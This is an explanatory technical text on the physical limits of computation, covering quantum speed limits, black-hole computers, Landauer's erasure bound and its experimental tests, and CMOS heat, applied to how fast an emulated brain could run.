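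Dividing the laptop's operations per second by its number of bits gives about 2.5 × 10^19 flips per second for each bit. Light needs 3 × 10^-10 seconds to cross the ten-centimetre laptop. (A caption in the paper omits the minus sign and gives the crossing time as 10^9 seconds.) Each bit could therefore flip about 7.5 billion times before a signal from the other side reached it, which makes the laptop highly parallel.

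The laptop's total number of operations per second is the same however it divides its energy among its gates. If it divides the energy equally among N gates, each gate has 1/N of the energy and runs at 1/N of the speed. A long chain of dependent steps would still finish sooner on a few fast gates than on many slow ones. Compressing the laptop also speeds up such a chain, because signals travel shorter distances.

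The compression has to stop when the machine becomes a black hole. For one kilogram, this happens at a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, far smaller than a proton. The black hole would still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but on only 3.8 × 10^16 bits. Each bit would take about as long to flip as a signal takes to travel around the hole, so every bit could affect every other within roughly one operation, which makes the computation entirely serial in Lloyd's terms.

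Nobody knows whether anyone could program a black hole or read out its results. Lloyd's calculation assumes that whatever falls in comes out, in altered form, in the hole's radiation. A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. At 10^15 operations per subjective second, that is enough for about three billion subjective years. The hole would have slightly too little memory for the 10^17 bits assumed earlier for an emulation, but memory grows with the square of the mass, so a 1.6-kilogram hole would have enough.

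Even the uncompressed laptop would be almost impossible to operate. It has to remove its errors, which it can do only by radiating them from its surface. At 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin, the surface can radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits per second, so the machine can tolerate at most about one error in 10^10 operations. Radiating bits at that rate would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

### What gravity adds

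Black holes limit larger machines too. Hsu, in *Physical limits on information processing*, combines the average-energy bound with the fact that too much energy in too small a space collapses into a black hole. The energy a region can hold without collapsing grows in proportion to its width, and so does the maximum rate of operations. Doubling a machine's width therefore only doubles its maximum rate, even though its volume grows eightfold. Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, uses the same two facts to count the operations a region can complete while light crosses it, and finds that the number grows with the region's surface area rather than its volume.

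These limits are very loose. For a machine ten centimetres wide, Hsu's bound comes to about 10^77 operations per second, but reaching it would require more than ten times the Earth's mass.

A single serial processor has a tighter limit. Gorelik points out that Bremermann allowed for a processor's energy but not its size. An operation takes at least h/mc² seconds, and at least as long as light takes to cross the processor. Adding mass shortens h/mc², but a heavier processor must be larger to avoid gravitational collapse. Above about 55 micrograms, it must be so large that light takes longer than h/mc² to cross it. The shortest possible operation therefore takes about 10^-43 seconds, so no serial processor of any mass can exceed 10^43 bits per second. One processor working at that rate could do all of the reference brain's operations one after another and still reach S = 10^28.

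### Applying the bound to the reference brain

If throughput were the only constraint, the ultimate laptop, at 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, could run the reference brain at S = 5.4 × 10^35. Published estimates of S go no higher than about 10^8, so this limit doesn't exclude any of them. Even an emulation that tracked single molecules, which would need 10^43 operations per subjective second, could run 54 million times faster than the original brain.

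The bound requires very little energy. If each operation took a single change of state, the minimum for a whole machine running 10^15 operations per second would be 1.7 × 10^-19 joules. That is about one electronvolt, the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery. A millionfold speed-up would take about a million electronvolts, the energy equivalent of two electrons' mass.

The laptop couldn't reach 10^35, because its signals would arrive too late. With the reference brain's long-range delay of 10 milliseconds, the speed of light limits a machine ten centimetres across to S = 3 × 10^7, and using more energy would not raise this limit.

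### Ordinary matter

Nearly all the energy of an ordinary object is locked up in the mass of its particles and can't operate gates. What a machine can use, if it is to stay in one piece, is limited by the strength of its chemical bonds. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put covalent bonds, the strong bonds that hold molecules together, at about one electronvolt. With E equal to one electronvolt, the minimum time for a change of state is

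h/4E ≈ 10^-15 seconds

Hydrogen bonds are about ten times weaker, so a device that relied on them would need 10^-14 seconds.

Sandberg's bond-energy limit is also 10^15 transitions per second. This agreement isn't independent evidence, since both limits amount to dividing a bond's energy by Planck's constant.

The electric force between two charges leads to a similar time. Lloyd calculates that a gate that uses this force takes π/(2α) times as long as light takes to cross the gap between the charges, where α is the fine-structure constant, about 1/137, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. The ratio is about 215 at any distance. Two electrons 1.4 nanometres apart have an interaction energy of one electronvolt, and a gate made from them would take 10^-15 seconds. Moving them closer would speed up the gate, but the energy would soon exceed what chemical bonds can hold.

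Throughput is still sufficient at these speeds for all but a molecular emulation. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. Lloyd notes that if each stored one bit and changed 10^15 times per second, the total would be 10^40 operations per second. That is enough to run the reference brain at S = 10^25, but a molecular emulation could run at no more than a thousandth of normal speed.

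The serial limit, 1/(Dτ), is much lower. If τ is the time for a single transition, D must include every sequential transition in a time step. Adding a neuron's inputs takes 14 rounds, each with perhaps ten transitions as digits carry over. The machine must then calculate the neuron's new state, store it, check it for errors and route any output to thousands of other neurons.

Suppose all this takes 10,000 transitions in sequence for each subjective millisecond. Then D is 10^7, and at 10^-15 seconds per transition, S is at most 10^8. The table shows how much S depends on that assumption.

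| Transitions in sequence per subjective millisecond | Maximum S at 10^-15 seconds each | Maximum S at 10^-12 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^12 | 10^9 |
| 100 | 10^10 | 10^7 |
| 10,000 | 10^8 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^6 | 1,000 |

Nobody has designed such a machine, so 10,000 is a guess. Purpose-built circuits might need only 1,000, while an emulation with time steps of 0.1 milliseconds would need ten times as many transitions as one with steps of 1 millisecond. But the limit is clearly nowhere near 10^35. At S = 10^8, signal delay also restricts the machine to about 3 centimetres across, so faster gates wouldn't help unless the machine also became smaller.

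Existing electronics take far longer than 10^-15 seconds per operation. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a transistor on a modern 5-nanometre chip uses about 10^-16 joules per operation. With that much energy, the bound would allow switching in 1.7 × 10^-18 seconds, and a device that switches in a picosecond is 600,000 times slower. Reilly and Lloyd attribute this to the fact that each operation moves millions of electrons, whereas the bound assumes a single quantum system.

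Some quantum computers reach the bound but are slow because they use so little energy. Lloyd found that in quantum computers that store bits in the magnetism of atomic nuclei, each flip takes exactly the minimum time for the energy involved. A flip that takes a microsecond needs only a billionth of an electronvolt.

### Jordan's objection

All these calculations assume that each operation needs its own change to an orthogonal state. In *The ultimate speed limit for computers* (Physics Today, 2009), Levitin calls the bound "an absolute law of nature, just like the speed of light", regardless of the hardware or algorithm. This is correct for changes of state, but it is less clear whether it also holds for computation.

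*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan 2017) gives a counterexample. (Jordan quotes the average-energy bound as h/2E, the value for long sequences of states rather than a single change, but his argument doesn't depend on the factor of two.) He starts with a computation of G gates and adds a clock, a row of quantum bits that records how many gates the machine has applied. Interactions between the parts link the clock to the computation, so the machine applies the next gate when the clock moves forward one place and undoes the last one when the clock moves back. The computation then behaves like a particle moving along a line.

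If the particle had a definite position, the machine would pass through G orthogonal states, and the usual limit would apply. Jordan instead spreads the particle into a wave about as long as the whole computation. He puts about G idle steps before the real gates and another G after them, so that the wave can start before the first gate and finish after the last. Because the wave is so broad, its state at any moment overlaps heavily with its state a moment earlier, and it passes through only about three orthogonal states during the whole computation, however large G is.

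The time at which any one gate acts is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked, so the gates still act in order. A wave also spreads as it travels, and Jordan checks that this doesn't ruin the result. With 2G idle steps at each end, a final measurement has at least an 88% probability of finding all G gates complete.

In this design, the number of gates per second per unit of energy grows in proportion to G, so energy alone can't limit the speed of computation. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, accepts this and adds that a realistic limit also needs assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast it can send it. Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, gives a much simpler example, in which one quantum bit uses non-orthogonal states to solve a problem faster than the bound allows for classical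 hardware.

But Jordan's basic design is fast only relative to its energy. If the strength of the interactions stays fixed, the design gets slower as the computation gets longer. The gate rate falls as 1/G, while the energy falls even faster, as 1/G². A modified design keeps the gate rate constant. To make the rate increase with G while the energy spread stays constant, the interactions would have to get stronger in proportion to G. For the 10^15 operations in one subjective second, they would have to be 10^15 times as strong, which no material could provide.

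Jordan leaves open whether another design could increase the speed without limit while keeping both the energy and the interactions bounded. He suggests that capping the strength of the interactions may be enough to restore a speed limit. If so, the estimate for ordinary matter still holds, but its few electronvolts would refer to the strength of the interactions instead of the energy, since the forces between atoms and electrons cap the interactions at roughly the same value.

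Limited density and signal speed set a weaker limit. A gate can't act on two quantum bits faster than a signal can travel between them. If the bits are atoms 0.2 nanometres apart, light takes 7 × 10^-19 seconds to travel between them, about a thousandth of the minimum time set by bond energy. If 10^17 bits are packed together at that spacing, light takes about 3 × 10^-13 seconds to travel between two typical bits.

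Noise could be a more serious obstacle. A computer that works with almost no energy is easy to disturb, and Jordan doesn't know whether his design can tolerate imperfect parts or a noisy environment. The basic version also needs one clock bit for every gate. He can use fewer clock bits, but then more bits have to interact at once, and he hasn't found a way to keep those bits close together.

The design has two other drawbacks for an emulation. Its single clock steps through the gates one at a time, so at 10^15 gates per second it would run the reference brain at about S = 1. Many clocks in parallel would be faster, but they would have to stay synchronised. The wave is also as long as the computation, so no intermediate result is ready at a definite time. An emulation that had to respond to its surroundings every subjective millisecond would need to finish one wave and start another each time,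 losing most of the energy saving.

### Quantum algorithms and serial depth

Quantum computers can also save time by using fewer steps. Shor's algorithm factors large numbers in far fewer steps than any known classical method, and Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps instead of N. This would speed up an emulation only if it reduced the number of steps that have to happen in sequence.

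Quantum computing does not, in general, let a computer skip the intermediate steps of a process. A quantum computation consists of layers of gates, and each layer acts on the state that the previous one left behind. Jordan's design keeps these layers in order, and its running time still grows at least in proportion to the number of gates. Grover's √N steps also have to run one after another. His algorithm saves time by exploiting the structure of search, which an arbitrary step-by-step process may lack. No known quantum algorithm can compute the thousandth state of any such process without going through something like the 999 before it.

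Some processes have shortcuts. We can use a formula to calculate where a planet on a simple orbit will be in a thousand years without simulating the motion in between. Neurons respond nonlinearly to thousands of changing inputs, and nobody has found a comparable formula for them. Finding one for part of the brain would reduce D for that part on any kind of machine.

*Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) makes the broader claim of a quadratic runtime advantage for all computations, which would include serial ones. If this held up in working hardware, an emulation could run faster than a count of classical steps suggests. The speedup would still be finite, and signals would take just as long to cross the machine.

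## The energy cost of erasing information

A gate can in principle pass on all its energy when it changes state, but erasing information always uses some up. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release at least a certain amount of heat for each bit it discards, however good its hardware is.

### Landauer's principle

The minimum heat for erasing one bit is

kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, put this at 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, or 0.018 electronvolts.

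Erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat because the laws of physics never turn two different microscopic states into the same one. Suppose a memory holds either 0 or 1, and its surroundings can be in any of W states. Together they have 2W possible states. Erasing the memory sets it to 0 whatever it held before. The 2W starting states must still lead to 2W different final states, and since the memory now has only one state, the surroundings must have 2W. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of states, so the entropy of the surroundings rises by k ln 2, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

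The second law of thermodynamics gives the same answer more quickly. de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025), in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*, write the law as

ΔS + Q/T ≥ 0

where ΔS is the change in the system's entropy and Q is the heat it gives off. Erasing a random bit changes the memory's entropy by −k ln 2, so Q is at least kT ln 2.

An imaginary engine proposed by Leo Szilard in 1929 shows how erasing a bit with less than kT ln 2 of work would break the second law of thermodynamics. A box contains a single gas molecule. A device finds out which half of the box the molecule is in, inserts a wall, and lets the molecule push the wall back, which extracts kT ln 2 of work from the heat of the surroundings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues credit Charles Bennett with showing in 1982 that the device can, in principle, measure and record the molecule's position without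 using any energy. But it has to erase the record before it can start again, and erasure takes at least as much work as the engine extracted. If erasure took less, each cycle would turn heat from the surroundings into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids.

The figure of kT ln 2 is an average. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says it applies only when there are two possible states, both equally likely, and a single heat bath. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, which lowers the minimum to 0.47 kT ln 2. If the computer has another copy of the bit or can work out its value, the minimum is zero.

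### Operations that cost nothing

Landauer's principle applies only to logical operations that lose information, though people often take it to mean that every operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output, and it has no minimum dissipation. Copying a bit into a blank memory cell has no minimum either.

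An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Two random inputs carry two bits of information, while the output carries 0.81 bits because it is 0 three times out of four. If the gate discards its inputs, it loses 1.19 bits per operation on average and must release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat. A gate that keeps its inputs needn't release any heat.

Wolpert generalised Landauer's bound in *Extending Landauer’s Bound from Bit Erasure to Arbitrary Computation* (2015). The least work needed by a device that will be reused depends only on the logical function it computes, not on how it is built. The paper also covers devices that receive a different mix of inputs from the one they were designed for. That would matter for an emulation, since patterns of brain activity change from moment to moment.

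### Power as a limit on speed

Landauer's bound doesn't mention time, so it limits speed only if power or cooling is limited. If an emulation erases N bits per subjective second and the machine has power P,

S ≤ P/(N kT ln 2)

At room temperature, the reference brain's 10^17 erasures per subjective second take at least 0.29 milliwatts at S = 1 and 290 watts at S = 1,000,000. A machine working exactly at the bound could reach S of about 70,000 on the brain's 20 watts, and 3.5 × 10^12 on a gigawatt, the output of a large power station.

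Real circuits use far more energy than the Landauer bound. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that modern computers use a billion times the bound. Reilly and Lloyd's figure for a single transistor operation, 10^-16 joules, is only about 35,000 times the bound, but a computer also uses energy to move data and run the rest of the chip.

| Energy per erased bit | S = 1 | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
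| Landauer bound | 0.29 mW | 0.29 W | 290 W |
| One transistor operation (10^-16 J) | 10 W | 10 kW | 10 MW |
| A billion times the bound | 290 kW | 290 MW | 290 GW |

The last row probably overstates the power required. A factor of a billion is reasonable for a whole arithmetic operation, and the reference brain discards a hundred bits per operation. Applying that factor once per operation instead of once per bit reduces the power from 290 gigawatts to 2.9 gigawatts, which is still ten million times the Landauer minimum.

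Cooling a computer lowers the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit only if the machine can release its heat somewhere cold, such as deep space. The bound is proportional to temperature, so it is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300 kelvin. But if the surroundings are at 300 kelvin, a refrigerator has to pump the heat up to that temperature, and even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to bring the total back to the 300-kelvin figure. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel similarly says that the temperature that matters for the brain is that of the skull and blood, because the brain's entropy has to leave through them.

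### Why faster erasure costs more

A computer can reach kT ln 2 only by erasing infinitely slowly. The simplest models of a memory use a microscopic bead in water, which sits in one of two wells (places where its energy is low). The left well represents 0 and the right well 1. Erasing means moving the bead to the left well if it isn't there already, and the water resists the motion. Oikawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport*, give the minimum work for an erasure that takes a time τ as

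W ≥ kT ln 2 + γD²/τ

where γ is the drag on the bead and D measures how far its range of likely positions has to move. Halving the time doubles the second term.

The formula comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with an 18th-century problem about how to move a pile of sand with the least effort. Here the pile is the probability of finding the bead at each position. The method that uses the least energy moves each part of the pile at constant speed, without any part overtaking another.

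The extra energy needed to erase a bit quickly depends heavily on size. Suppose a bead 500 nanometres across has to move 500 nanometres, and half of all beads are already in the correct well. The extra energy is then about 0.13 kT if the erasure takes a second and 130 kT if it takes a millisecond. Making everything a thousand times smaller reduces the drag a thousandfold and the squared distance a millionfold, so erasures would need the same extra energy if they took a nanosecond and a picosecond respectively.

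If an emulation runs S times faster on the same hardware, each erasure has to finish in 1/S of the original time. Once the second term dominates, the energy per erasure grows in proportion to S. The number of erasures per second also grows in proportion to S, so power grows as S².

More hardware can avoid most of this, because a computation rarely has to wait for an old bit to be erased before taking its next step. It can write to a blank cell while the machine clears the old one slowly. At S = 1,000,000 the reference brain erases 10^23 bits per second. If each erasure takes a nanosecond, 10^14 bits are being cleared at any moment, about a thousandth of the 10^17 bits of memory assumed earlier. For the nanometre-scale bead, a nanosecond erasure uses only about 20% more energy than the Landauer bound. Allowing a microsecond would bring the energy even closer to the bound, but the machine would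 need as many cells for clearing as for the emulation itself.

Accuracy also costs energy, though less than one might expect. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, study very fast erasures that must succeed with a given probability p. They assume that the operator can only tilt the two wells and raise or lower the barrier between them. The minimum work is then approximately

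W ≈ m₂q²/(μτ(m₂ + q²))

Here μ is the bead's mobility (the inverse of drag) and m₂ is its mean squared distance from the midpoint before the erasure. The erasure has to move every bead that starts on the wrong side, within a distance |q| of the midpoint, to the correct side, and |q| increases with p. As p approaches 1, the work levels off at m₂/(μτ). With complete control over the shape of the wells, the limit is half that.

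In the simplest example, where the bead starts in a single bowl-shaped well, raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% takes about 7% more work, while making the erasure ten times faster takes ten times as much.

### Measuring the heat

No one could test Landauer's principle directly for half a century because the heat involved is so small. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues used laser light to create two wells that trapped a glass bead two micrometres across. They lowered the barrier between them, tilted the wells so that the bead ended up on the chosen side, and raised the barrier again. They used the bead's motion to calculate how much heat it had released. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

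Two years later, Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer measured the work of erasure with a feedback trap, in which a camera tracks a bead in water and a computer applies the force the bead would feel in a double well. Slow erasures took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work, close to the predicted 0.69 kT. In a control experiment, similar movements that didn't reduce the number of possible states could be done with no net work, so the work measured in the first experiment was due to the erasure rather than to moving the bead.

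Jeongmin Hong and colleagues tested the principle in 2016 on a device closer to real computer memory. They reset tiny magnets, each storing one bit in the direction of its magnetisation, and used the magnetisation's response to the applied field to calculate the energy lost. The result agreed with Landauer's value to within two standard deviations.

In 2025, Oikawa and colleagues became the first to reach the minimum work for erasures of limited duration. They trapped silica beads 500 nanometres across with a laser that scanned back and forth 16,000 times per second, which let them shape the wells almost as they liked. Each run consisted of more than 5,000 erasures, and they used three different beads for each set of conditions. The work required matched the theoretical minimum to within experimental error at every speed they tried. The bead ended up on the correct side 98.4% of the time,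 which corresponds to erasing 0.88 of a bit. The work required fell when they deliberately accepted more errors.

Water is a poor medium for a fast memory because it resists movement. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) instead used a tiny springboard in air. It vibrates 1,090 times per second and loses energy slowly, over about two milliseconds. An electric force controlled by a feedback loop created two energy wells separated by a barrier of 12.5 kT. The same group had previously come within 1% of the Landauer bound with slow erasures.

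For fast erasures, the researchers trained a neural network on a computer model of the springboard to find ways of moving the wells that took little work, then tried these methods on the real device. A simple hand-designed method failed more than 10% of the time when the erasure was much shorter than two milliseconds. The learned methods failed between 0.1% and 1% of the time. In an earlier test of erasures lasting one vibration, just under a millisecond, learning had cut the work to a quarter.

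During a very fast erasure, the springboard has no time to release heat. Squeezing two wells into one then doubles the springboard's temperature and takes kT of work on average, instead of 0.69 kT. Barros and colleagues estimate the minimum work as kT plus a term inversely proportional to the erasure's duration, for a total of about 2.1 kT when the erasure lasts one vibration. The learned methods used slightly more. The second term shrinks with less friction, so a resonator with low enough friction could erase a bit in a single vibration for little more than kT. If it vibrated a billion times per second, this would take a nanosecond.

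Emulations would need much greater reliability than this. An emulation that erases 10^17 bits per subjective second would get 10^14 of them wrong at a failure rate of 0.1%. The reported energies also include only the work done on the memory itself. The laser used by Oikawa and colleagues delivered about 3 milliwatts to the sample, which in one second is 10^18 times the Landauer bound.

### Norton's challenge

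The philosopher of science John Norton disputes the principle itself. In 2005 he argued that the usual derivation wrongly assigns a random bit an entropy of k ln 2, as if the bit were a gas molecule free to move between the two halves of a box. But a stored bit stays in one half. We may not know which half, but Norton doesn't think our ignorance gives the memory any extra thermodynamic entropy.

He agrees that the standard way of erasing a bit releases heat. This method begins by removing the barrier, which lets the bead wander between the wells and creates k ln 2 of entropy. But he denies that anyone has shown that every possible method must include such a step.

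The philosopher James Ladyman and colleagues responded in 2007 with a proof that doesn't rely on counting the states of a random bit. They imagined a machine that erases bits using less than kT ln 2 of energy per bit, and connected it to a one-molecule engine like Szilard's. Together they would turn heat from the surroundings into work with no other effect, which would break the second law. Norton replied in 2011 that the steps allowed in this proof could be combined to break the second law. In 2013 Ladyman and Katie Robertson answered that he hadn't shown this, and that the allowed steps couldn't be combined to erase a bit without using energy.

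The argument from conservation of states also answers part of the objection. The same erasing procedure must work whether the bit is 0 or 1. If the surroundings can start in any of W states, the two bit values must lead to separate sets of W final states, 2W in all. Norton could still say that this doubling isn't an increase in entropy when the bit had a definite value all along. But the power use of a machine that erases 10^17 bits per subjective second depends on the average over many bits.

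Norton's other argument would raise the minimum entropy that computing must create instead of lowering it. A process that creates no entropy is balanced, so at molecular scale, thermal motion pushes it backwards as often as forwards. According to Norton, making the end of a step r times more likely than its beginning requires creating at least k ln r of entropy. Odds of 20 to 1 require about 3k, more than four times k ln 2. This applies to every step, including those that erase nothing.

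A computer needs much better odds. At 10^15 to 1, each step would release 35 kT, or 50 times the Landauer bound. If the reference brain needed 10^17 such steps per subjective second, Landauer's bound would still hold, but the minimum power at S = 1,000,000 would rise from 290 watts to 14 kilowatts.

However, one driving mechanism can move many bits at once. If a single clock pulse advances a million gates, the pulse needs 35 kT to be reliable, which is only 0.000035 kT per gate. Each bit also has to be kept from slipping back, but a barrier can do that without releasing its energy as heat. In the springboard experiments, a barrier of 12.5 kT protected the bit, while a slow erasure dissipated only about 0.7 kT. These experiments don't settle the matter, because nobody measured the entropy created by the control equipment, which would include the entropy Norton describes.

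### How close the brain is to the limit

At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. If the brain erases 10^17 bits per second, as assumed here, it uses about 70,000 times the minimum energy required. But nobody has measured how many bits a brain erases.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computers on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit. He was responding to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had estimated the gap at about a factor of a million, citing the thousands of ions that neurons pump to send each signal.

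Cannell's case has three main parts. The first concerns reliability. If a bit is held in place by an energy E, thermal noise flips it with a probability of about

e^(−E/kT)

and an error rate low enough for computing requires about one electronvolt, over 50 times the Landauer bound. Ordinary circuits lose all of that energy whenever they erase the bit. The second part is wiring. Cannell estimates that moving a bit along a wire costs 0.1 to 1 electronvolt per nanometre. With about a million kilometres of nerve fibre carrying 10 bits per second, this comes to roughly one watt. The third is arithmetic. He treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier with 8-bit precision, which needs about 100,000 charge carriers to average out the noise and uses about 6,000 electronvolts per operation. At 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, that adds another 0.1 to 1 watt. He takes the brain's actual budget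 to be about 10 watts.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post signed DaemonicSigil, argues that none of the three is a law of physics. A machine can recover all but kT ln 2 of the energy that holds a bit in place. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. The brain's arithmetic also needn't be analogue. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.32 electronvolts instead of 6,000.

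Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which throw away the energy of each bit, and he agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. The forum post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* lists his narrower claim that the brain is close to the best possible trade-off between size, speed, heat and energy for a practical 10-watt computer.

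He still maintained that kT ln 2 applies only to an erasure that takes infinitely long or fails half the time. In a comment on *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, he also accused his critics of averaging over many erasures, which doesn't show that a machine can reliably erase a particular bit at a particular time.

The experiments support Cannell on time, since faster erasures do use more energy, but not on reliability. Slow erasures of the springboard memory failed less than 0.1% of the time while using close to kT ln 2 of energy, rather than 12.5 kT, the height of the barrier. That energy is an average, and the amount varies from one erasure to the next, but nearly all of them succeed. No experiment has come near the error rates that computers need, and all of them relied on bulky external equipment. Cannell's figure of one electronvolt is, if anything, too low for existing hardware,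 since a transistor operation uses about 600 electronvolts.

His wiring estimate of about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre has the same status. It is close to what wires on real chips use, which supports it as an estimate for wires that charge and discharge with every signal, but not as a limit on other ways of sending information. Another participant in the discussion cited an analysis in which an optical link uses about 6,000 electronvolts per bit at any length. By Cannell's own figures, light would then use less energy than wire beyond 6 to 60 micrometres. Cannell guessed that switching the longer connections to light would perhaps halve the energy used by wiring.

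For accelerated minds, the dispute is about how much power a given S requires. If Cannell is right and hardware never becomes much more energy-efficient than the brain, an emulation needs about 10 watts times S, or 10 kilowatts at S = 1,000 and 10 megawatts at S = 1,000,000. On DaemonicSigil's figure for digital multiplication, 10^15 multiplications take 50 microjoules, so a mind at S = 1,000,000 could run on 50 watts. The reference brain, which allows for more discarded bits, needs 290 watts at the same S.

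Even 10 megawatts is about a hundredth of a large power station's output, so Cannell's figure doesn't rule out a millionfold speed-up for a single mind. Running such a mind would be expensive, though, and a million of them would need 10 terawatts, several times the world's average electricity consumption. Cooling would also be much harder, because a machine at S = 1,000,000 can be at most about 3 metres across if its signals are to arrive on time, and all 10 megawatts would have to leave through its surface as heat.

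## Heat from fast switching and how it is removed

Ordinary chips release far more heat than the Landauer bound requires, because of the way they switch. Nearly all of them use CMOS, a type of circuit in which transistors connect each wire either to the supply voltage, for a 1, or to ground, for a 0. The wire and the transistor inputs attached to it have a capacitance C. To raise them to a voltage V, the supply has to deliver a charge of CV at that voltage, which takes an energy of CV². Half of this turns into heat in the resistance along the way. The other half stays on the wire until the wire switches back to 0, and then it turns into heat too. Each switch therefore loses

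CV²/2

whatever the resistance is. Frank and Knight (1997), in *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, worked this out for the chips of their day. A capacitance of 30 femtofarads at 1 volt loses 1.5 × 10^-14 joules per switch, about five million times the Landauer bound at room temperature.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

If a chip's clock ticks f times per second, and a fraction a of its total capacitance C charges and discharges in each cycle, the chip uses a power of

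P = aCV²f

Doubling the clock rate doubles the power if the voltage stays the same. But transistors need a higher voltage to pass charge faster, so a chip near its top speed can run faster only if the voltage rises. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock rate, the power grows as the cube of the clock rate. Running such a chip 20% faster takes 73% more power, and each operation uses 44% more energy.

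For three decades, chipmakers got faster clocks without much of this penalty by shrinking their transistors, following rules that Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. If all dimensions and the voltage shrink to 0.7 of their previous values, each transistor's capacitance does too, so each switch loses a third as much energy. The clock can then run 1.4 times as fast and twice as many transistors fit into the same area, yet the heat per square centimetre stays the same. Clock rates rose even faster. Borkar, an engineer at Intel, found that they doubled with each generation of chips, partly because designers put fewer gates in sequence between clock ticks.

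Dennard's rules stopped working in the mid-2000s. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) names two obstacles: engineers had difficulty getting voltages below 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick. Part of the voltage problem is thermal. Some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross a transistor that is switched off. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, give the minimum voltage as

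V ≥ (kT/q) ln r

where q is the charge of an electron and r is the ratio between the currents that flow when the transistor is on and off. At room temperature, each factor of ten in r takes 60 millivolts, so a ratio of a million takes 0.36 volts, with nothing to spare for speed or for differences between transistors. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else follows Dennard's rules, the heat per square centimetre doubles with each generation.

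Chipmakers stopped raising clock rates in 2007, according to Shape of Code. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) put consumer processors at 3 to 4 GHz, and the fastest now run at around 5 GHz. Transistors kept shrinking, and chipmakers used the extra ones to build more processing units that work in parallel. If power grows as the cube of the clock rate, two processors at 80% of the original rate use about as much power as one at full speed, and together they do 1.6 times as much work. But a calculation in which each step depends on the one before takes 25% longer.

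Heat will probably limit clock rates even more in future. Frank and Edwards calculated from the chip industry's roadmap, IRDS's *More Moore* (2022), that chips could do 14.6 times as much work per unit area by 2037, but only if they released about eight times as much heat. A graphics chip that now uses 700 watts would use 5,600. Keeping the heat constant would mean slowing a 3.18 GHz processor to 440 MHz, and the work per unit area would only double. The roadmap gives separate projections for the maximum clock rate and for a "thermally constrained average frequency".

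Even today's clock rates depend on most of the chip being idle. According to Frank and Edwards, if a 2022 chip were packed as densely as possible with gates that all switched constantly, it could run at only about 1 MHz per watt, or 100 MHz at 100 watts.

### Energy per operation

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical energies for modern chips. The right-hand column compares them with the Landauer bound for a single bit.

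| Operation | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer bound |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one gate | 0.1 to 100 femtojoules | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 150 femtojoules | 50 million |
| Sending a bit across the chip | 600 femtojoules | 200 million |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 1 to 10 picojoules | 350 million to 3.5 billion |
| Reading a bit from main memory | 5 picojoules | 1.7 billion |

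Moving one bit across a chip takes four times as much energy as an arithmetic operation. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, and this hardly changes when the wire gets thinner, so wires have gained much less from shrinking than transistors have. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis in which wires already accounted for about half of all switching energy.

Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, uses up to 700 watts and performs up to 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. At those rates, each operation takes 0.7 picojoules, nearly five times the energy needed for the arithmetic alone. With 8-bit numbers, the peak rate is 3.96 × 10^15 operations per second, or 0.18 picojoules each. The reference brain's 10^15 operations would therefore take 180 to 700 joules per subjective second on this chip, compared with 20 joules in the brain.

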